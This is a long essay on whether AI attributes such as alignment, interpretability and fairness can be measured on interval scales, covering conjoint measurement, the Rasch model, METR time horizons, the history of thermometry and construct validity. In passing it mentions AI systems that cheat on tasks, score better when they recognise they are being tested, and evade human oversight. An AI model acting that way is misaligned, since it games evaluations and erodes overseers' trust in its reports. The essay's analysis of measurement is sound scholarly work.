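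Andrew Kyngdon objected in 2008 that the Rasch model is not a case of conjoint measurement. Representational theory starts from relations that people observe among objects, whereas the Rasch model connects its parameters to probabilities, which are already numbers and can't be observed directly. The objection counts against treating a good fit as proof that an attribute is quantitative, but researchers can still estimate the probabilities and test whether their order satisfies the axioms.

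Michell raised another difficulty, which he called the Rasch paradox. Suppose people always passed items below their ability and always failed items above it. Every cell of the table would then be 0 or 100 per cent, and the data would contain only an order. The Rasch model derives its distances from the randomness in people's answers, so removing the randomness removes the interval scale. This is odd for a measuring instrument, since a balance becomes more informative with less noise. One can reply that the distances are still real if the amount of randomness is stable, but that amount then acts as the unit and has to be the same for everyone. With a language model, engineers partly set the amount themselves, by choosing how much chance enters into each word.

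Physicists build standard sequences with their apparatus, but Günter Trendler argued in 2009 that psychologists can't control conditions well enough to do the same. His argument is weaker for AI, because an engineer can reset a system and run it on the same item a thousand times. Perline and colleagues note that a person can't give independent answers to the same item over and over, which is why they had to pool people with equal total scores.

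### What happened with people

Perline and colleagues ran the test on two data sets. One came from the US Board of Parole and recorded nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released prisoners, such as schooling and employment. The other contained the results of an intelligence test taken by about 1,100 Danish military recruits. They grouped people by total score, calculated the share of each group who "passed" each item, and checked every combination of three groups and three items.

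Here is one combination from the parole data:

| Total score | Few prior convictions | Finished school | Few prior imprisonments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 15% | 18% |
| 4 | 12% | 24% | 52% |
| 5 | 30% | 33% | 73% |

This table fails in the same way as the hypothetical one, since 15 is greater than 12 and 52 is greater than 33, but 18 is less than 30. The failure is weak evidence by itself because each row describes between 61 and 84 people. Chance could easily move a figure by 5 points, so the true order of the 15 and the 12 is uncertain.

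In the parole data, 24 per cent of the combinations that could reveal a violation did so (690 of 2,916). For the recruits, 11 per cent did (625 of 5,586). Perline and colleagues could not attach a significance level to these rates, but the rates can be compared with what chance would produce. Nine different rates can fill a three-by-three table in 42 orders that rise along every row and down every column. In 22 of these, the conditions for double cancellation hold in one direction or the other, and 6 of the 22 violate it. A table that was orderly but otherwise random would therefore violate double cancellation in about 27 per cent of the cases where it could. The comparison is rough, because the combinations overlap and the parole data were not perfectly orderly, but the violation rate was barely below this level for the parole data and clearly below it for the recruits.

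For comparison, Perline and colleagues cite a 1972 study by Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt of how loudness depends on the sound reaching each ear. The violation rates in that study ranged from 0.2 to 2.6 per cent. Loudness, which Campbell thought nobody could measure, came much closer to satisfying the axiom than the parole items did.

The parole results also show that an overall fit statistic can mislead. The usual one should be about 1 when the Rasch model holds. For these data it was 0.91, a fit that the researchers call "really too good", yet six of the nine items changed difficulty from one score group to another. These failures had little effect on the scores, however. When a computer searched freely for the transformation of the percentages that came closest to additivity, the resulting abilities correlated at 0.997 with those from the Rasch model, so people's relative positions were robust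 even though the evidence for equal steps was poor.

Later researchers have tried to separate real violations from sampling error. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved a Bayesian method that estimates the probabilities of correct answers while requiring them to obey the axioms' order restrictions. He tried it on simulated data and on a reading test designed to have equal intervals. In an earlier dissertation of the same title, Domingue (2012) found that fitting the Rasch model to some data that do not follow it squeezes the lower abilities together. The resulting distortions were small in simulations of how people use school test scores.

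Equal intervals matter most when people compare gains. Ballou (2012), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, examines schemes that assess teaching by how much pupils' scores rise. These schemes treat a 10-point gain as the same amount of learning for weak and strong pupils. Ballou says that for scores from item response theory, this requires pupils and items to form an additive conjoint structure, which is difficult to confirm. The psychologist Norman Cliff, quoted in *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?*, thought in 1993 that test data contained too much error for the evidence of interval scales to be compelling.

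### Latent scales for AI systems

AI researchers have quickly adopted these models. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) treats language models as test-takers whose task is to grade short answers. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fits a Rasch scale to nine language models' ratings of written comments and checks whether the thresholds between neighbouring rating categories are in the right order. That check can reveal a badly used rating scale, but it doesn't test whether a language model's severity and a comment's content combine additively.

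*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) shows why a latent variable that fits the data well may not be the intended one. When statistical models reduce benchmark scores to a few underlying factors, one factor often dominates, and Kearns argues that it is largely a proxy for the size of the language model. His alternative, which separates size from capability, fitted a large set of leaderboard results better and predicted new benchmarks more accurately. Better prediction is a good reason to prefer a model, but it does not establish whether equal differences on the model's scale represent equal differences in the attribute being measured.

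None of these studies appears to test double cancellation, and there seems to be no published test of it on a table of AI systems by items. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) does list conditions to check before comparing ability estimates across groups of test-takers, including that the items fit the model and work the same way for each group.

Data that fit some popular statistical models perfectly would still fail the conjoint test. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each benchmark its own difficulty and slope. Suppose one benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and another has difficulty 0.5 and slope 3. An AI model with capability 0 scores 50 per cent on the first and 18 per cent on the second. An AI model with capability 1 scores 73 per cent on the first and 82 per cent on the second. The order of the benchmarks has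 reversed, so independence fails and no additive numbers can represent the table. A Rasch model avoids this by giving every item the same slope.

### Hours as a scale of ability

METR's time horizon reports ability in hours of human work, so it appears to escape these problems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

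The hours come from a curve much like Rasch's. For each AI system, METR's original method fits

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The horizon is the time at which p is one half, so log₂(t) = α/β. If all systems share the same slope β, the natural measure of ability in this model is the logarithm of the horizon, and each doubling of the hours adds one equal step.

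Adding one step on a logarithmic scale of ability is different from doubling the ability. Suppose one system has a horizon of 2 hours and another has 4. With time in hours, the base-2 logarithms are 1 and 2, so the second system seems to have twice the ability. With time in minutes, they are 6.9 and 7.9, and it seems to have only 14 per cent more. The second horizon is twice as long in either unit, but the ratio of the abilities depends on which unit the analyst used.

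Whether the steps are equal is an empirical question. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. They used a Rasch-type model in which a task's difficulty could rise along any smooth increasing curve with the time humans take to complete it, whereas METR's method assumes a straight line against the logarithm of that time. The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 15-minute task was hardly more difficult for the systems than a 4-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their two models predicted held-out results better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used.

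They also plotted the abilities from their model directly, without converting them to hours. After they adjusted the zero and unit, the points almost matched METR's published ones. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. The points matched this closely only because the curve is nearly straight, and nothing guarantees that it will stay that way for tasks longer than today's.

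Measuring horizons in hours has other limits. METR found that horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so an hour of human work does not represent the same difficulty in every domain. It also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can automate, because the remaining failures may each take more effort to fix. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis. The ratio of two horizons is therefore more reliable than either number of hours.

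Nguyen and Fithian list, as a condition for the horizon to be valid, that one number per system and one per task describe the results well. They assume this condition holds and do not test the conjoint axioms. Their one piece of indirect evidence is that giving all systems the same slope predicted new results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of the 12 measures. With separate slopes, one system could be better than another on short tasks and worse on long ones, which would violate independence. But the shared slope may have predicted better partly because it leaves fewer values to estimate, and the comparison does not check double cancellation on individual tasks.

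### A test that would settle more

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether alignment, defined as following a published specification, has an interval scale. The auditor could run five systems many times in each of five scenarios, which vary in how strong an incentive they give to break the specification, and record how often each system complies in each scenario. The resulting five-by-five table contains 100 three-by-three tables. For interpretability, the rows could be models, the columns could be kinds of question, and each cell could record how often people correctly predict the model's answer after reading its explanation.

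The auditor tests independence first, and many tables will probably fail that test. If one system cheats less than another in coding but more in bookkeeping, no single number for each system can explain both results. The auditor could then narrow the attribute to conduct in coding and start again.

Noise is the main problem in testing double cancellation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 35 and 40 per cent, the auditor needs about 1,500 runs in each of the two cells. Repeated runs can also be less informative than they look. In the METR data, 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, whereas METR's type of model with independent runs would predict about 60 per cent. A table full of rates of 0 and 100 per cent leaves little to test, as in Michell's paradox. The auditor would need either scenarios in which systems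 comply only some of the time, or columns that each average over a family of similar requests. With averaging, the randomness comes partly from the choice of requests.

The auditor should expect a few violations even if the attribute is additive. As with cycles, the auditor can simulate runs from the best-fitting additive table and check whether the real data violate the axiom more often. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* develops a baseline of this kind for human tests, where samples are often small. Passing also means little unless the table had a fair chance of failing. A single three-by-three table that passes is weak evidence, because 36 of the 42 orderly ways to rank its nine rates satisfy double cancellation. In larger tables, independence and double cancellation can both hold even when no additive numbers can reproduce the table's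 order, so the auditor would also need to check more complicated cancellation conditions.

Luce and Suppes show that with three or more factors, a stronger form of independence makes double cancellation unnecessary as a separate assumption. For example, an auditor could vary the system, the scenario and the amount of time pressure. The ordering of system-scenario combinations would then have to be the same at every level of time pressure, and the ordering for each other pair of factors would have to be the same at every level of the third.

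Engineers could try to build a standard sequence. They might adjust how long a weaker system can reason until it does as well in a hard scenario as it did in an easier one, then repeat the adjustment from the new setting. The adjustments would be equal steps, provided that another pair of scenarios gave matching steps. If extra reasoning helped in some scenarios and hurt in others, the sequence would fail, but the auditor would have discovered this by experiment.

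### Which statements the result permits

If independence fails, an auditor can call one system more aligned than another only in particular scenarios, unless it does better in all of them. If independence holds but double cancellation clearly fails, the auditor can call one system more aligned across the tested scenarios, but has no additive scale to justify saying how much more.

If the table passes demanding tests of both, and there are enough systems and scenarios to rule out most alternative sets of numbers, the auditor can compare differences. The auditor could then say that the improvement from version 1 to version 2 was twice the improvement from version 2 to version 3, and this would describe the systems, not just the numbers assigned to them. Calling one system "twice as aligned" as another would still be meaningless, because the zero is arbitrary. If the Rasch model fits as well,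 the auditor can say that one system's odds of complying are twice another's in every tested scenario. This is a precise claim about behaviour and is more useful to a buyer than a ratio of alignment scores.

When researchers have only fitted a model, their claims about equal differences depend on that model being right. A developer can say that a system's time horizon doubled from 2 hours to 4. To call this the same gain in ability as an earlier doubling, the developer needs evidence that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take, over both ranges. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty does not rise evenly in this way between 2 and 30 minutes.

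## Whether an ill-defined attribute can be measured at all

The tests for order, merging, addition and conjoint structure start from a working definition. An auditor who defines alignment as following a published specification can count violations and look for cycles, but a critic can still object that this is not what people mean by alignment. Perrier calls many AI attributes "ill-defined", which can mean at least four things, some of which obstruct measurement much more than others.

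### Four ways to be ill-defined

Vagueness in an attribute prevents close comparisons, but other comparisons can still be made. Even height is a little vague, because someone measuring a person has to decide whether hair and shoes count, as Jacobs and Wallach point out in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). Suppose a specification forbids chatbots to give medical advice. In 100 conversations each, chatbot A clearly breaks the rule in 4 and arguably in another 3, while chatbot B clearly breaks it in 12 and arguably in another 2. A's rate is between 4 and 7 per cent and B's is between 12 and 14, so A does better however we classify the doubtful cases. If B had only 6 clear violations, a ruling that counted A's doubtful cases but not B's would put B ahead.

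"Interpretability" is ambiguous as well as vague, because the word covers both how well people can predict a model's outputs and how much of its computation researchers have traced. Two opposite rankings of the same models may therefore not conflict, since each could be ranking a different attribute. An auditor can easily remove the ambiguity by naming the two attributes separately and scoring each one.

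Giving the fairness criteria new names does not settle the moral dispute between them. Fairness is what philosophers call an essentially contested concept, meaning that people understand it in several ways, some of which conflict. ProPublica and Northpointe could have agreed on every figure in the COMPAS data and still disagreed about whether the tool was fair, because they would have disagreed about which comparison ought to matter when a court decides someone's future. Researchers can still measure either criterion, but even with more data they cannot present one of them as the measure of fairness.

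An attribute may also lack a theory that connects it to what people can observe. If alignment means having the right goals, we would need to know how a system's goals show in its behaviour, and whether they are stable enough to look for. Without such a theory, an auditor whose two tests disagree cannot tell which one is wrong, and has little basis for predicting behaviour in situations that neither test covered. The lack of a theory obstructs measurement more than vagueness or ambiguity does, but research could supply one. Alignment is contested too, since people disagree about whose values a specification should contain.

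### Letting the procedure fix the meaning

Operationalism would remove all these problems by defining an attribute as whatever a stated procedure measures. The physicist Percy Bridgman set out the view in 1927. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces it partly to his laboratory, where he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down, so he had to devise new ones to know what pressures he had reached. "We mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", he wrote. On this view, the length of a table, measured with a ruler, and the distance to the moon, measured by timing light, are strictly two concepts. Bridgman allowed one name for both if the procedures agree wherever both can be used, but only as a practical convenience.

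Stevens promoted operationalism in psychology, where it suited his broad definition of measurement. Perrier comes close to operationalism about AI, since he says that what AI is depends "on how we choose to measure it".

The view encourages honest reporting. A cheating rate on a named benchmark has a definite meaning, whatever alignment turns out to be. Bridgman also warned against extending a concept beyond the range of its procedure, a useful warning for anyone applying a single-agent score to a team.

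A procedure cannot mismeasure an attribute that it defines. If alignment is the score on a benchmark, a model that has memorised the answers is aligned by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this automatic reliability among the problems that turned most philosophers against operationalism. Another was Carl Hempel's complaint that operationalism produces too many concepts for the simple, systematic theories that science needs. *A Theory of Measurement* (Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller 2016) adds that operationalism makes knowledge hard to accumulate, because anyone with a new test must first show that it gives the same values as the procedure in the definition.

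Defenders of operationalism can adopt a milder version. Stevens himself treated operational definitions as open to improvement, and the philosopher Elina Vessonen argues that a moderate operationalism about psychological attributes is compatible with cautious realism. The milder version is sensible, but it gives up the claim that the procedure alone fixes the meaning, because a definition can improve only if there is something it can capture better or worse.

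### Requiring the attribute to exist first

Realists hold that an attribute exists independently of any procedure for measuring it. Their best evidence is how scientists treat error. Physicists call one instrument more accurate than another and try to reduce measurement error, which makes little sense if each instrument defines its own quantity. Realism also explains why different procedures often agree, since on this view they measure the same attribute.

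Joel Michell, a realist about measurement, thinks numbers are ratios between amounts of a quantity, so measuring something means discovering such a ratio. Researchers therefore have to test the hypothesis that an attribute has amounts that stand in ratios before they can claim to measure it. By this standard, existing scores for interpretability, fairness and alignment are not measurements yet, however useful they may be.

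One objection is that researchers often need an instrument before they can run the test. Nobody could have checked whether two steps of temperature were equal without some kind of thermometer. Michell can reply that provisional instruments do no harm as long as people treat them as provisional. Also, tests of transitivity and double cancellation need no instrument, because they require only comparisons. The reply works for attributes that people can already order, and it makes Michell's demand less severe than it first appears.

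Denny Borsboom adds a causal requirement. He holds that a test is valid for an attribute exactly when the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid because hotter surroundings make the mercury expand. A test of alignment might be valid if systems have goals and those goals produce the behaviour in the test. But a rate of violations cannot be a measured attribute in this sense, because it summarises the violations and does not cause them. Similarly, a gap in false positive rates does not cause the errors from which an auditor calculates it.

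Requiring an attribute to cause what we observe seems to exclude much that people usefully measure. Socioeconomic status, for instance, consists partly of income and education and is not simply a hidden cause of them. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *Position* by accepting definitions in which a concept either causes the observable facts or consists of them. Borsboom could answer that a score for a concept that consists of those facts is an index, not a measurement.

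A thermometer reading helps us predict what else a hot object will do, because temperature has effects besides making mercury expand. A system's rate of violations helps us predict its conduct in new situations only if something stable in the system produces the violations, and showing this takes separate evidence.

### Measuring with an unfinished definition

Model-based accounts of measurement, which Eran Tal and Luca Mari have helped to develop, allow measurement to begin before the attribute is fully defined. They distinguish an instrument's reading from the claim someone makes about the object. Inferring the claim from the reading requires a model of the whole measurement process, including the object, the instrument and the surroundings.

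A steel rod a metre long grows by about 0.12 millimetres when it warms by 10 degrees. If someone asks for the rod's length without giving a temperature, and anything from 15 to 25 degrees would be a reasonable reading of the request, the answer is uncertain by about 0.12 millimetres, and a finer ruler will not reduce that. Specialists call this definitional uncertainty. Chatbot A's range of 4 to 7 per cent is similar. More conversations would reduce the error due to chance, but only a sharper rule about medical advice would shrink the range that comes from doubtful cases.

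The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two requirements for good measurement on these accounts. The assumptions in the model must fit accepted theory about the quantity, and results must agree across different instruments, environments and models. Instruments may agree because they share a mistake, as several alignment tests might if they all used the same AI judge. Requiring a fit with theory is meant to catch such mistakes, but it helps little when there is almost no theory about the attribute.

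Definitional uncertainty also does not cover moral disagreement. Any value in the range for the rod is close enough for most purposes, but verdicts on COMPAS would range from "fair" to "unfair", and the midpoint would be uninformative.

### How people measured temperature before they could define it

The history of thermometry, which the philosopher Hasok Chang has studied, is the best case for measuring an attribute before defining it. People began by sorting things from cold to hot by touch. Thermoscopes, which showed changes in heat without a numbered scale, made the order more reliable, and thermometers then added numbers.

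Different liquids do not expand in proportion to one another as they warm, so putting numbers on temperature raised the question of which liquid to trust. To check that mercury expands equally for each degree, we would already need a way to measure degrees. Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that "equal steps of temperature" has no definite meaning until people choose a standard liquid, so there is no earlier fact about which liquid expands evenly.

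Some experimenters had hoped to test thermometers instead of simply choosing one. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc did this by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50. But if a thermometer showed 48, either its liquid expanded unevenly or water did not take up heat evenly, and finding out which would have required a thermometer already known to be reliable.

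In the 1840s Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. He didn't need a definition of temperature for this. The test could rule out a type of thermometer, but it could not show that air thermometers were accurate, since they might all share an error.

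Thermodynamics supplied what these comparisons could not. A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and gives out the rest to something cold. For an ideal engine that could run equally well in reverse, the ratio of heat taken in to heat given out depends only on the two temperatures. It makes no difference whether the engine runs on steam, air or anything else. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, could therefore define the ratio of two temperatures by

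T(hot) / T(cold) = Q(in) / Q(out),

where Q is an amount of heat. Between boiling water and melting ice, the ratio is about 1.366. If we keep 100 degrees between those two points, melting ice must be 100/0.366, or about 273, degrees above zero. So the theory provided a true zero as well as equal steps.

Mach was right that people have to choose a temperature scale, and Thomson himself proposed two. On his first, from 1848, a drop of one degree always yields the same amount of work from a given amount of heat, which amounts to using the logarithm of his later scale. After Thomson, however, people could choose a scale without relying on any particular liquid, and could calculate how far each kind of thermometer deviated from it.

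Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Each stage starts from existing practice and corrects it. People trusted the first thermometers because they mostly agreed with touch, and later used them to show that touch can mislead, as when metal feels colder than wood in the same room. The reasoning is circular, but each round made theory and instruments fit together better.

### Whether AI attributes could follow the same route

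Bradburn and colleagues note that a concept can start out rough and become precise, as temperature did. Interpretability and alignment could therefore still get a proper scale, even though their definitions are loose today. But thermometry succeeded because people agreed about the clear cases, different instruments responded to the same physical state, and a theory eventually explained why the instruments disagreed.

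Interpretability could pass through the early stages. In a counterpart of Regnault's test, researchers would give the same explanations to several groups of readers and check whether the groups ranked the models in the same order. They could then compare that ranking with one based on how much of each model's computation they had traced. Agreement would suggest a common attribute, and disagreement would also be useful if a theory could explain it. However, a model may be easy for engineers to follow and hard for patients, so interpretability may be a relation between a model and its readers.

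For alignment, the missing theory would have to explain how training produces a system's dispositions, and therefore why the system follows its specification in coding but not in bookkeeping. A theory that correctly predicted behavior in untested situations would do for alignment much of what thermodynamics did for temperature, but it would not determine what the specification should contain.

The analogy is weakest for fairness. Thermodynamics could be used to work out which reading to correct when two thermometers disagreed. Statisticians can already explain why two fairness criteria disagree about COMPAS. The two groups reoffend at different rates, and the predictions are imperfect. Neither criterion needs correcting, because each is an accurate measure of what it counts. People want to know which of the two should guide decisions, and they can't learn that from further theory of the algorithm.

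Moral views may also improve by iteration. People test principles against their judgements about particular cases and revise whichever they find less convincing, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium. This can rule out some definitions of fairness. Hardly anyone would now defend one that counts refusing a loan because of the applicant's race as fair. But two careful groups may settle on different principles, and they have no counterpart of the heat engine to give them both the same answer. A moral realist can insist that one group is mistaken, but would still have to explain how an auditor could find out which.

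Thermometers also had the advantage that water does not respond to the choice of scale. Jacobs and Wallach describe how school districts encouraged teachers to teach to the test by scoring them on their pupils' results. AI developers can likewise train a system on whatever a published score rewards. Later versions of the score may then measure systems that earlier versions helped to shape.

### Loose concepts and measures built for a purpose

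Some attributes may be ill-defined by nature. Bradburn and colleagues distinguish pinpoint concepts, such as age, from what the philosopher Otto Neurath called *Ballung* concepts, after the German for a congested urban area without clear borders. Instances of a *Ballung* concept resemble one another in overlapping ways but need not share any one feature. Poverty, health and quality of life are typical examples, and fairness also fits the description well.

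Bradburn and colleagues hold that an interval or ratio scale is inappropriate for an ill-defined concept. People can report a table of indicators, combine them into an index, or pick out one precise part of the concept that suits their purpose. Medical researchers have taken the third approach to race. Epidemiologists define it by regional heritage, which may be linked to the risk of disease, while geneticists define it by patterns in the genome. Both definitions discard most of what the word ordinarily means, and findings under one do not carry over to the other.

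An index can mislead when nobody has justified its structure, as the Hamilton scale for depression shows. The scale runs from 0 to 52, with up to 4 points for suicidal thoughts or attempts, 6 for insomnia and 4 for fidgeting. A patient who has attempted suicide can get the same score on these items as one who sleeps a little badly and fidgets. A sedative could therefore lower the total without treating depression. An alignment index with many items about tone and few about sabotage would have the same fault.

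On the purpose-relative view, a regulator who wants to prevent wrongful refusals of credit should measure how often a bank refuses creditworthy people in each group, and should not call the result "fairness" in general. Bradburn and colleagues admit that this makes results hard to compare. Two treatments may both be said to improve "quality of life" when one trial measured pain and the other measured mobility. A developer could also choose whichever purpose makes its product look best, unless someone else sets the purpose first.

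Another objection is that this approach might give up too early, since temperature once looked loose too. Bradburn and colleagues can accept this, because they say people should treat a newly constructed concept as a pinpoint concept once it proves useful in precise predictive principles. Interpretability and alignment could still turn out to be such concepts. Fairness will probably continue to need different measures for different purposes.

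The distinction also affects how to read a report that gives several numbers. Three scores might be estimates of one value, so that the differences between them are errors. Or they might describe three parts of a loose concept that has no single correct value. An auditor should say which is meant, because averaging the scores makes sense in the first case and may hide what matters in the second.

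### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things like intelligence and trust without settled definitions. They call such an attribute a construct because they have to define it in theory and infer it from evidence. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a short history of test validity. Early testers counted a test as valid for whatever it predicted, and later ones also asked whether its questions covered the subject. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity for attributes that have no single criterion to check against, and in 1989 Samuel Messick brought the various kinds of validity under that heading. In his account, validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of the scores,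 so the same test can be valid for one use and not for another.

Cronbach and Meehl's method relies on a nomological network, their term for a set of expectations about how the construct relates to other things. For example, an interpretability score based on explanations should be higher for models whose behaviour engineers can predict in new cases. It should not merely reflect how short or fluent the explanations are, and it should stay much the same with a different group of readers. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, compare the method to narrowing down an unknown with several separate restrictions. Each expectation rules out some candidate measures, but no single one establishes that a measure captures the construct. They also point out the method's main weakness, which is that an expectation may fail because the theory behind it is poor rather than because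 the measure is.

Messick named two main ways for a measure to fail. It can leave out part of the construct, as an alignment test does if it covers only coding. Its scores can also depend on something other than the construct, for example if systems score better when they recognise that they are being tested.

Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron accept the method in principle but criticise how researchers apply it to happiness and well-being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they object that researchers often avoid theorising about well-being and rely on the beliefs of questionnaire respondents. Validation then becomes a narrow technical exercise. An alignment benchmark could similarly pass validation by correlating with user ratings and other benchmarks, even if no one had explained what alignment is. Ordinary people's beliefs are still evidence, since a theory of well-being that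 contradicted most people's judgements would be hard to accept, but the criticism is strongest when those beliefs are the only evidence.

### Construct validity in AI evaluation

Jacobs and Wallach applied these ideas to algorithmic fairness. They divide construct validity into seven aspects and illustrate them with socioeconomic status, teacher scores, COMPAS and a health-care model that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how much care they needed.

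| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | One experienced teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content | Does the measure cover the construct and nothing else? | COMPAS counts new arrests, which miss some crimes and include some innocent people |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A teacher with excellent reviews got a low score |
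| Discriminant | Does it follow something it should not? | Only 18 per cent of the patients the health-care model selected were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what people already know about the construct? | Income mostly shows the known link between status and health, but students from wealthy families are an exception |
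| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Low scores cost some teachers their jobs |

Jacobs and Wallach also apply the approach to fairness. Some traditions require a single agreed understanding of a construct before anyone can establish validity, which would rule out measuring fairness. Jacobs and Wallach require only that people state which understanding they are measuring. They regard equal error rates and equal predictive values as measures of different understandings of fairness, so the argument over which to use is about values. They say that conducting this argument in mathematics hides it from the people the system affects.

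This seems the right way to treat a contested attribute, but every result then depends on the stated understanding, and there is no guarantee that any formula captures it. Jacobs and Wallach mention four philosophical accounts of equal opportunity, and think that comparing rates between groups could capture at most one or two of them.

Wallach and colleagues extended the approach to generative AI. They separate a broad background concept from an explicit definition, the instrument that applies it and the resulting measurements. To measure how much a chatbot demeans social groups, for instance, researchers would first choose the groups and list linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal. They would then decide who identifies the patterns and how, and count the patterns found. A critic could object to the definition if the list leaves out slurs, or to the instrument if the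 people labelling the text had poor instructions. Separating the definition from the instrument lets people without technical training join the argument about definitions. Without an explicit definition, labellers have to use their own, as in two well-known tests of stereotyping, where they had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or none, and slightly under half reported no evidence of construct validity. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes writing definitions in a standard form, as patterns with slots to fill. For example, "compares a group to an animal" has one slot for the group and another for the animal. A worksheet then helps people judge the result.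 Dell and Rambachan warn that researchers can now use AI models to draft many plausible definitions with very little effort, but still have the harder task of justifying one.

The problems are worse for agents that carry out long tasks. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating such agents and found that 26 reported no measure of rater agreement that corrects for chance. Good agreement would not be enough, because raters can agree perfectly about a distorted test. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of tasks in an airline-booking test. Another study classified 194,955 benchmark questions and found none that covered evading human oversight, a subject most people would consider part of alignment.

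Caban also proposes multiplying the validity of each stage of an evaluation. If task design keeps 70 per cent of the valid signal, simulated users 80 per cent and judging 75 per cent, the whole evaluation keeps 42 per cent. Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a proved result, and the multiplication would require validity itself to have a ratio scale. The heuristic is useful as a warning that a flaw at one stage can survive careful work at the others.

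### Whether validity evidence can replace the axioms

Evidence of validity helps establish whether a score reflects the intended attribute, while the order and additivity axioms determine which arithmetic on the score describes that attribute. A score can satisfy one requirement without the other. For example, a panel's grades for interpretability may be valid but support only a ranking, while the share of replies containing "hibiscus" has a true zero but is not a valid measure of safety.

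The usual validity evidence consists largely of correlations, which are a poor test of whether a scale's steps are equal. Suppose four systems score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on one scale, and 1, 4, 9 and 16 on another that squares those scores. The two sets correlate at 0.98, so almost any outside evidence that supports one scale will support the other. Yet the step from the third system to the fourth is equal to the step from the first to the second on the original scale, and more than twice as large on the squared scale (7 against 3).

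The two kinds of evidence overlap in what social scientists call structural validity, which concerns whether the formula for a score matches the structure of the construct. Wallach and colleagues add up demeaning phrases, so a reply with three counts as three times as demeaning as a reply with one. That rule may be sensible, but a single vicious phrase can seem worse than three mild ones. Researchers could test monotonicity by asking people to compare replies and checking whether adding the same phrase to both ever reverses the order. Such tests would fit naturally into validity research, but researchers usually report correlations, which do not test monotonicity.

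The axioms cannot replace evidence of validity either. A judge who always prefers the longer answer has transitive preferences, even if length is not the attribute we want to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues argue more generally that scores support a comparison between systems when the quantities they estimate are comparable and the scores measure them validly.

The two requirements can also conflict. Narrowing alignment to conduct in coding, for example, may restore independence and so support claims about "how much more". But the narrower score leaves out conduct that a buyer would expect an "alignment" score to cover, so the auditor has to rename the score or collect new evidence that conduct in coding reflects conduct elsewhere.
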